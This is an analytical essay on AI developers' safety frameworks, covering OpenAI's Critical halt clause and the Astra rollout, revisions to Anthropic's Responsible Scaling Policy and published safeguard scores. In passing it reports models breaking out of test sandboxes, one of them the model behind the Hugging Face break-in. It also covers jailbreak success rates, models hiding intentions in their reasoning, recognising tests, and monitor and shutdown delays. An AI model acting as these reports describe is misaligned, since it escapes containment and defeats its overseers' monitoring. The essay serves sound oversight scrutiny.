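A clause that defers the details of its safeguards can sound strict, because it often names a level or standard as though those details existed. The quickest check is to search for them. OpenAI's framework has an appendix explaining its High standard but no explanation of its Critical standard. Verbs are another clue, since a developer that says it will "develop", "define" or "specify" its safeguards hasn't yet said what they are.

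When a company promises to decide later which protections a model needs, a critic has nothing to test until it decides. This differs from a vague promise, such as "robust" filters, because a critic can already ask how many attacks those filters stop.

What the company must do until it specifies the safeguards also matters. A clause that lets work continue in the meantime offers almost no protection. OpenAI's clause is better because it requires a halt.

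### The wording of OpenAI's Critical clause

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The entries for biological weapons and AI self-improvement use the same wording without "standards" after "controls", a difference that looks accidental.

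OpenAI's halt on "further development" ends once it has "specified" the safeguards, even if it has not built them. Another passage partly fills this gap by requiring Critical models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Neither passage requires OpenAI to publish what it has specified, so an internal document would be enough. The halt clause also leaves open whether "further development" means work on the model that triggered the halt or on every model of similar ability.

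The phrase "Critical standard" has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean the High standard applied earlier, because OpenAI uses the words "sufficiently minimize" for both levels and adds only that Critical models need this protection during development as well as before release. In that case, OpenAI could apply a test it already had. The phrase could also mean a stricter standard, since OpenAI would otherwise have little left to specify, and OpenAI would then need to write a new test.

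OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It did not promise to do so, and its forecast turned out to be wrong.

### What the public could read as Astra approached the threshold

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

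OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements but allowed other work to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. The framework uses the word "halt" for a model that has reached the threshold, but OpenAI only suspected that Astra had.

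The record at each date looks like this:

| Date and finding | What the public could read about safeguards | Published Critical standard | Who judged the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI can't rule out Critical ability | A list of steps, including isolated test environments, stronger protection of weights and monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra | None | OpenAI decided which work could continue |
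| 18 August: Astra may be Critical | Examples of new rules on isolation and monitoring | None; OpenAI announced changes to the framework | OpenAI decided which work could resume |
| 1 September: Astra is Critical | Two general aims, descriptions of safeguards and some test results | None in the framework | OpenAI judged them sufficient for release |
| 3 September: OpenAI begins the rollout | OpenAI had promised more detail in a system card, a report that accompanies a model | None in the framework | OpenAI, two days earlier |

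The August update contains the best evidence that OpenAI had some internal standard. OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and that all work with Astra had to meet the "strictest level". One fairly exact example is that breaking into a single program or supporting service should not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet. But OpenAI presented these rules as examples, and readers could not see the full requirements or the less strict levels.

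On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. Four days later, in a single post, it classified Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The public therefore never saw a period when Astra was officially Critical but still without adequate safeguards, the situation the halt clause describes.

This doesn't show that OpenAI evaded the clause. OpenAI paused some work before it had to, which is more cautious than waiting for a formal classification. It could also argue that it had specified a Critical standard by 18 August, when it said it had defined the new requirements. Outsiders can't check this from the posts because OpenAI never promised to publish the specification.

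### The closest OpenAI came to a standard

In the September post's section on the safeguards that critical abilities require, OpenAI sets two aims for models with Astra's level of cyber ability. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

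These aims are more definite than "sufficiently minimize" because they describe what must not happen. They don't specify how skilled the malicious users might be, how often a safeguard may fail, or how fast "rapidly" is.

In OpenAI's published tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting a forbidden request past the model's refusals within eight tries, although Astra also has separate classifiers and account monitoring to stop what the model doesn't refuse.

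Another test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with cyber safeguards switched off. Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence about a known kind of failure, but weaker evidence about kinds that OpenAI hasn't seen yet.

The results would mean more if OpenAI had published a pass mark beforehand. Readers can see that 91.5% is better than 59%, but they don't know whether OpenAI would have delayed Astra at 85%.

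A second Critical release shows that a full standard would need to cover more than refusals. In November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model designed to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A model sold for this work can't simply refuse it, so safety depends heavily on how OpenAI chooses its customers and what happens if someone steals a customer's account. The aims OpenAI set out for Astra contain no rule on either.

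### Sorting the later announcements

OpenAI's September proposals for safety cases cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several practices that an auditor could look for. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning. The second rule is meant to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring, because a model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

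Other proposals leave the difficult details unspecified. OpenAI says monitors should have "high recall" and developers should set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, but it doesn't propose a figure for either in that account. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz isn't sure the proposals would be enough, but he thinks they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

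The post of 18 November goes further by describing measures that OpenAI says it has already introduced. OpenAI divides its protections among research, internal use and public release. With details from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, its main statements sort as follows:

| Statement | Type | What a reader could ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments for frontier models have no live internet access | Named measure | Does the rule have exceptions? |
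| Sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries isolate models in several layers | Named measure | Has anyone tried to break through all of them? |
| Staff can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order | Measurable result | How often does OpenAI test this, and with what results? |
| Safety cases require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training | Judgement | Stronger than what, and how strong is enough? |
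| Protections must be sufficient at each stage | Judgement | Who decides, and by what test? |

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If OpenAI still allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to check it, as in August, a model could act for an hour before the 35 seconds began. OpenAI's September proposals would shorten that delay by pausing a run automatically after a serious alert.

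The named measures help outsiders, who can now ask whether a particular control exists. But they don't amount to a Critical standard, because OpenAI could have every control in the table and still not know whether they were enough for a model twice as capable as Astra.

### The case for waiting

A developer that specifies safeguards years ahead has to guess what the model will be like. OpenAI wrote version 2 almost sixteen months before it suspected that Astra was Critical. A list of safeguards written then might have focused on people misusing a chatbot and paid too little attention to agents that attack other companies' systems during a test.

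Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that very specific commitments may be inappropriate for more capable future systems, because developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing quickly. They suggest that a framework could state the outcome and require a safety case to show that a particular model achieves it. Their version has four parts:

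- an objective, such as keeping the risk of a certain disaster below a stated level;
- an argument that the system meets the objective;
- evidence for each step of the argument;
- a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Its scope can include an expiry condition. For instance, it might allow for one year of improvements in the tools people use with a model, after which the developer would need to write a new safety case.

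This would let OpenAI choose different safeguards for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber while holding both to the same objective. But somebody has to choose that objective. If it is only that safeguards must be "sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk", a safety case can run to hundreds of pages without defining "unacceptable".

Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative example of a more exact objective, which defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No developer could show from experience alone that the risk was below this limit, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event, by the rule used earlier for jailbreak tests. The developer would have to combine tests of individual safeguards with an argument about how they could fail together, and the result would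 depend heavily on whether that argument was sound.

Safety cases can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues report that critics in other industries consider adequate safety cases very difficult to write and review. There is little direct evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

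### Standards written under launch pressure

A company that waits also writes the standard when it has the most to lose from a strict one. By then it has paid for training, its engineers have built certain safeguards, and customers and competitors are waiting to see the model. If those safeguards stop 90% of attacks, a 90% standard would allow a release next week, while a 99% standard might require months of work. Under that pressure, the lower figure can start to look reasonable even if everyone is acting honestly.

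When OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

The Astra record doesn't show whether OpenAI adjusted its standard to fit the safeguards it had built. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, accepted expensive monitoring and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the record would look much the same if OpenAI had first built the best safeguards it could in the time available and then judged them sufficient. A standard published in advance would have made it possible to tell whether this happened.

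Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise developers more broadly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argue that developers make questionable assumptions about how quickly they can produce working safeguards for complex systems. They say that operating a nuclear plant legally requires a deep understanding of how the plant works and enough backup protection to survive several unexpected failures. NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the thresholds at which it would decide to stop.

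They reviewed OpenAI's framework of December 2023, not the version in force when Astra arrived. Their complaint that developers set no acceptable level of remaining risk still applies, since version 2 doesn't set a number either. But they believe anyone who creates artificial superintelligence with today's understanding will most likely cause a disaster, so a better-drafted clause would not satisfy them.

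The comparison with older industries partly supports flexibility. Buhl and colleagues recount that developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport once demonstrated safety by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that the rules didn't make companies examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. This history gives little support for a rigid list of safeguards and more for stating the acceptable risk first and having someone other than the developer review the safety case.

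Comparing AI with nuclear power also has limits, because engineers can predict a reactor's behavior much more reliably than a new model's. This makes an exact safety standard harder to write for AI, but it also makes it riskier to assume that a company can work out adequate safeguards in a few weeks.

A halt clause works only if the company notices in time that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company that makes this mistake may not start writing the standard until after the model has done damage.

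The company must also be able to afford to stop. Anthropic also left its ASL-4 safeguards to be written later. Collman and colleagues note that it once promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training, but later removed the promise. OpenAI's framework includes no such financial plan with its halt clause.

### What a developer could settle in advance

A developer can specify what its safeguards must achieve before choosing the safeguards themselves. For a Critical cyber model, it could commit to stopping a criminal group of ten skilled people with three months and $1 million. Engineers could decide later whether to rely on refusals, account checks or a method not yet invented. The commitment might assume too weak an attacker, but critics could point this out before the model existed.

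It could also specify what evidence will count. The framework might require a team with those resources to attack the finished system for a month, and treat one working exploit for an unknown flaw in a listed system as a failure. The team could come from outside the company, perhaps from one of the four groups that, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began a pilot of assessments inside OpenAI. OpenAI already sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so the main change would be to publish it before the test.

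Such a test would not cover a model that acts on its own. For that, the developer could have testers train a model to be hostile and measure how much of its harmful activity the monitors catch. OpenAI lists a test like this in its framework but would need to add the minimum share that the monitors must catch.

The third decision is when to publish. The natural deadline would be when a model reaches the High threshold, because that comes before Critical and is a sign that Critical may be approaching. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber in February 2026, about six months before it raised the alarm about Astra. If it had been required to publish a Critical standard then, outsiders could have criticised the standard and OpenAI could have revised it before anyone knew how Astra would perform.

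This deadline would give a company a reason to avoid classifying a model as High, so the duty should begin when the company can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI's precautions did in August. The company should also be free to correct a bad standard later if it publishes the change and the reason before it sees the new model's results.

OpenAI's recent proposals for the whole industry move partly in this direction. Anews reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on which monitoring improvements they must make before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which could make them very precise. But the reported requirement is again that developers show "sufficient" safeguards, so the agreement would need to define those safeguards as carefully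 as the thresholds.

The timing matters most for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI also hasn't written its Critical standard. One sign of that threshold is a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI took 25 days from its first warning about Astra to declare the model's safeguards sufficient. At the faster pace, a company that didn't stop could train almost a full generation in that time. If it relied on this sign alone, it would have trained several generations before halting. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but a company would have to recognise it quickly to halt in time.

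## Comparing versions of the same requirement

A developer can rewrite a safeguard several times without changing its name. The changelog at the back of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) gives the company's reasons for most revisions.

A reader can compare two versions of a requirement by checking the old and new clauses against each other on the six elements of a safeguard clause, from trigger to deadline. For each difference, the reader can then judge separately whether the new wording is more definite and whether it demands more of the company, since the two can change independently. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic began to allow six months of accumulated improvements to a model before a full reassessment, instead of three. An auditor can check either interval, but the new one requires less frequent testing. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed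 its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

### ASL-3 in each version

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It now applies ASL-3 protections, which include deployment and security measures, to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons.

The meaning of "ASL" has changed twice. In version 1, the term could refer to a class of models as well as a set of protections. Version 2 limited it to protections, and version 3 limits it further to the protections that Anthropic already maintains for existing models. The meaning of a statement that a model "meets ASL-3" therefore depends on which version the writer had in mind.

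| Version | Attackers that ASL-3 security should stop | Measures named | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A scope that Anthropic later saw a need to clarify | Detailed technical and operational safeguards | Preset tests of the model's abilities; intensive attacks on its safeguards by testers | The board approved the ability tests in advance |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A clearer list of who was in and out of scope; the only insiders explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | General standards and requirements for meeting them | Intensive attacks by testers before general release; a report on the safeguards | Anthropic, with internal critique and advice from outside experts |
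| 2.1, March 2025 | No change recorded | No change recorded | No change recorded | No change recorded |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | No change recorded | No change recorded | No change recorded |
| 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | None named in Anthropic's own plan | Classifiers, access controls, several ways of looking for jailbreaks, and unspecified security controls | A public Risk Report every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

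The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3 has one row because Anthropic's changelog lists no change to the ASL-3 entry after February 2026.

### Version 2 replaces lists with standards

Anthropic wrote its early safety levels as lists of controls. In version 2.0, it made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks. It also introduced different rules for different users. A model for general release still had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, but for internal use and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic would rely on access controls and monitoring.

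Outsiders lost requirements they could check individually, along with several numbers about testing. Anthropic had promised to keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a danger threshold, and to spend 1% of computing power on eliciting a model's full abilities during tests. It replaced these figures with more general duties, such as matching the effort it would expect from a real adversary. Anthropic said the science of testing couldn't yet support a precise buffer. That justifies calling the number provisional, but without any number, critics can't show that the buffer is too small.

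Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This may have made the policy more demanding, though less definite. It may be more demanding because Anthropic has to account for whatever evidence turns up when it makes its argument, while a model could pass a preset test that missed a new danger. But people can disagree far more easily about whether an argument succeeds than about whether a model passed a test.

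Changing a trigger can weaken a safeguard even if the safeguard's wording stays the same. Under version 1 of Anthropic's policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have needed the stronger ASL-3 protections. Anthropic later turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 at the level it had first considered.

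Anthropic discloses most of this in the changelog, but the headings can mislead. Under a heading about having "clarified" which attackers its security covers, Anthropic also reports dropping a commitment from the less strict ASL-2 standard to protect against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. It argued that models at that level weren't dangerous enough to need this protection.

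*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison of the first two versions, notes that version 1 dealt with "containment", which was supposed to cover both a model copying itself out of the company and someone stealing it, while version 2 deals only with "security". The paper concedes that the old ASL-3 measures did little about escaping models, so Anthropic gave up more in stated ambition than in actual protection. But readers who check only the lists of measures will miss that loss.

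### The insider footnote

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers those protections had to stop. It made the change in version 2.2 of its framework, which it describes as "a minor revision" to a footnote. Previously, the only insiders explicitly excluded from that range were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state, sophisticated or not.

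The new wording is clearer but sets a weaker requirement. An auditor who found in April 2025 that a skilled engineer could steal the weights without help might have called this a failure, but by June the standard no longer covered that case.

Anthropic defended the change separately for the two relevant dangers. For weapons, it worried about many people getting access to a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. For AI research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

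The argument about sabotage is sound but limited in scope. The argument about weapons is weaker, because one employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without filters or monitoring. Having few employees who could steal the weights makes a theft less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic could reasonably have judged the remaining chance of theft acceptable, but it didn't say how small it thought that chance was.

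Since version 2.2, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has been narrower on insiders than RAND's SL3, though the shared number 3 might suggest the two are equivalent.

### What became of ASL-4

Anthropic once committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It therefore had to have ASL-4 tests ready by the time it developed ASL-3 models. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 2.1, less than two months before the release of Claude Opus 4.

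The changelog refers only to "evaluations", which would show when a model needed ASL-4. Keeping that promise would not necessarily have shown outsiders which safeguards ASL-4 required. Version 2.1 did add some detail about the safeguards for models that speed up AI research, and a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. A model might be close to a threshold for weapons and far from one for AI research, so a single set of tests for "ASL-4" would add complexity. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which it could do without changing the list. The objection to grouping is fair, but Anthropic could have met it by promising to define the next threshold for each danger separately.

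Version 3 ended the idea of a future ASL-4 standard. Anthropic says that it found lists of controls for future abilities "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue. The closest thing to an ASL-4 standard is a pair of entries for models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons:

- In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model.
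- In its recommendations for the industry, it calls for a strong argument that even well-funded groups couldn't reliably misuse or steal the model. It says this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

Someone who quoted the recommendation as Anthropic's promise would overstate it by a wide margin.

### Plans, recommendations and reports

Throughout version 3, Anthropic separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for every developer, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It had previously committed to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It explains the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

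The policy contains conditional promises to delay development. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that passes its threshold for automated research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained. A similar promise applies if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic can't match them. Outsiders would struggle to invoke either promise, because Anthropic judges the evidence about its competitors.

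Anthropic's argument about competition explains why a company might refuse to bind itself, but not why it would make the safeguards less specific. Anthropic's reason for that is that it can't yet say in detail which tests or protections future models will need. It acknowledges the drawback that one developer's view of good risk management "may be very different from another's". Its preferred remedy is for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, but that would help only once someone has appointed them to do it.

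In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and says the change broke promises many people had relied on. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made a similar complaint in a statement of 18 November 2026, signed by the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, among others. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* (2026), the critics accuse Anthropic of quietly retreating from its earlier promises, and object that it no longer commits to pausing on its own if its safeguards are inadequate.

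Anthropic's texts support the central point. In the notes to version 2.0, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, but version 3 has no equivalent unconditional commitment. The word "quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic explains the change in the policy's introduction.

Parts of version 3 are at least as specific as before. For ASL-3, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. An auditor could check this by running the same attacks on the old and new filters and comparing the results. But on security, the ASL-3 entry mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls", so a reader has to look elsewhere to find out what they are.

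One place to look is the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes its models' dangers and the safeguards in place. Some of the rules about them are easy to check:

- Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier.
- At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version.
- The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.
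- About once a year, an outside party must review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

These rules mostly concern paperwork. The annual review, for example, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic can also change a safeguard after describing it in a Risk Report. It promises either to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. Replacing two filters with one and reporting it wouldn't by itself break a promise, so a critic would have to argue about the effect on risk.

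In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz values these reports because they often contain things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts anyone could specify a report in a way that a reluctant company couldn't game. The reports make Anthropic's reasoning easier to criticise, so they are better than a bare assurance, but they don't replace a standard the safeguards have to meet.

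### A goal with a date and a baseline

Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but that it will openly grade itself against them and try not to lower them just because it can't reach them. Some of the goals are more precise than anything in the policy.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set itself the goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks. By 1 January 2027, the method was to match or exceed the combined abilities of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find ways around its safeguards. The method had to work against the filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of success.

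This version is mostly precise. It gives a deadline, a baseline and an object to test, and it names the evidence, a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. But the quoted phrase is vague. If outsiders found two jailbreaks that worked on almost every dangerous question, while the internal system found 60 that each worked on one, two experts could disagree about which set was more substantial.

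Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal didn't require an outside judge. The company describes the comparison as covering its biological weapons filters. The goal also mentioned chemical weapons, and it's unclear whether Anthropic tested its filters for those too.

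A company can also meet a goal without maintaining the safeguard afterward. If bounty hunters overtook the automated system in 2027, Anthropic would still have met the goal it set in 2026. The company could fix this by turning each finished goal into a standing requirement and repeating the comparison every year.

### The part of the policy activated in November 2026

The most important use of version 3 so far came just before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission nine days earlier indicates that this part covers the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes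 Anthropic as having "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

Anthropic revised the relevant paragraph of its prospectus twice. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it.

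A model could meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic relied on the other way to meet it, "dramatic acceleration". This requires AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

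In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally achieve a 9-fold gain in a year from more computing power and better methods. Twice that rate means two years' gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold (9 × 2).

Informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, even though its definition included a number. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that factor would give a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still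 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion and hadn't seen the unredacted report. The number shifted the argument from the meaning of words to the evidence. Outsiders can't check much of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

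Anthropic based its November decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. Acting on a forecast is sensible when evidence arrives late, but Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

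Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its own plan contains five measures:

| Measure | What an auditor could check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security research projects | Whether Anthropic funded and finished them | How secure the weights must become |
| "Eyes on everything": logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats | Whether the logs exist and the searches run | Which work is critical, and how quickly staff must respond |
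| Systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour | Which methods Anthropic used | Which result would be bad enough to stop work |
| Internal testing that finds jailbreaks better than bounty hunters do | The comparison with the bounties | How to weigh different kinds of jailbreak |
| Risk Reports on all of these, with outside review | Whether Anthropic published them and who reviewed them | Whether Anthropic must act on criticism |

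The policy sets no dates for these measures, and none of them requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic says its filters had already met the jailbreak goal in October.

Even the outside review may not be required. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic requires a full external review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic said on 9 November that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold through its forecasts without having a released model that makes the full review compulsory. The policy's table seems to promise a review anyway, but according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

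Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safeguards could keep up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

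These steps are more concrete than most of the five measures, but listing them as safeguards that the threshold required would be a mistake. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes, which he hopes to "formalize over time". Anthropic said in its filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the policy's threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, had promised a report on where the company stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). To show what the activation changed, that report would need to give the state of each of the five measures before and after 10 November.

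## Comparing how precisely developers specify safeguards

Comparing developers can show whether a vague clause was avoidable. For example, if Amazon can name the encryption that protects its model weights, xAI would have difficulty arguing that it's impossible to be that specific.

The most detailed comparison is still the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, which scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

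Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying what others have published, though a practice that suits one company may not suit another. On 16 of the criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

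The overall score is a poor guide to how well a developer specifies its safeguards, since the criteria for security and deployment measures make up less than 9% of it. The scores on those criteria show this more directly.

### Scores for security and deployment

Stelling and colleagues scored targets separately from measures. A target describes what the safeguards must achieve, such as stopping criminal groups. The score for measures depends on how precisely the developer defines the safeguards themselves (60%) and how well it shows that they are enough (40%). These are the results for the 2025 texts, with targets judged on how well developers describe them in words:

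| Developer | Security target | Security measures | Deployment target | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 74% | 50% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 49% | 10% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| G42 | 90% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 30% | 10% | 19% |
| Google | 75% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Cohere | 25% | 19% | 10% | 15% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
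| Magic | 50% | 6% | 25% | 15% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 50% | 19% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Developers often set a good target but poorly specify the measures for reaching it. Meta scored 75% for its security target because it set a different goal for each level of risk, but only 10% for its measures because it hardly described how it would reach those goals. OpenAI does the opposite, listing security practices without clearly specifying the target they should meet.

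No developer scored above 40% for deployment measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored 40%, with 50% for defining their measures and 25% for showing that they work. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer proved its deployment measures would meet its own target. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check of these measures, and both made it optional.

Like OpenAI's framework, others tend to give less detail about safeguards at the more dangerous levels. In the scored version of its framework, Anthropic described ASL-2 security in six areas, including offices and suppliers, but gave only general outcomes for ASL-3. G42 defined deployment measures for its first three levels but not for the fourth.

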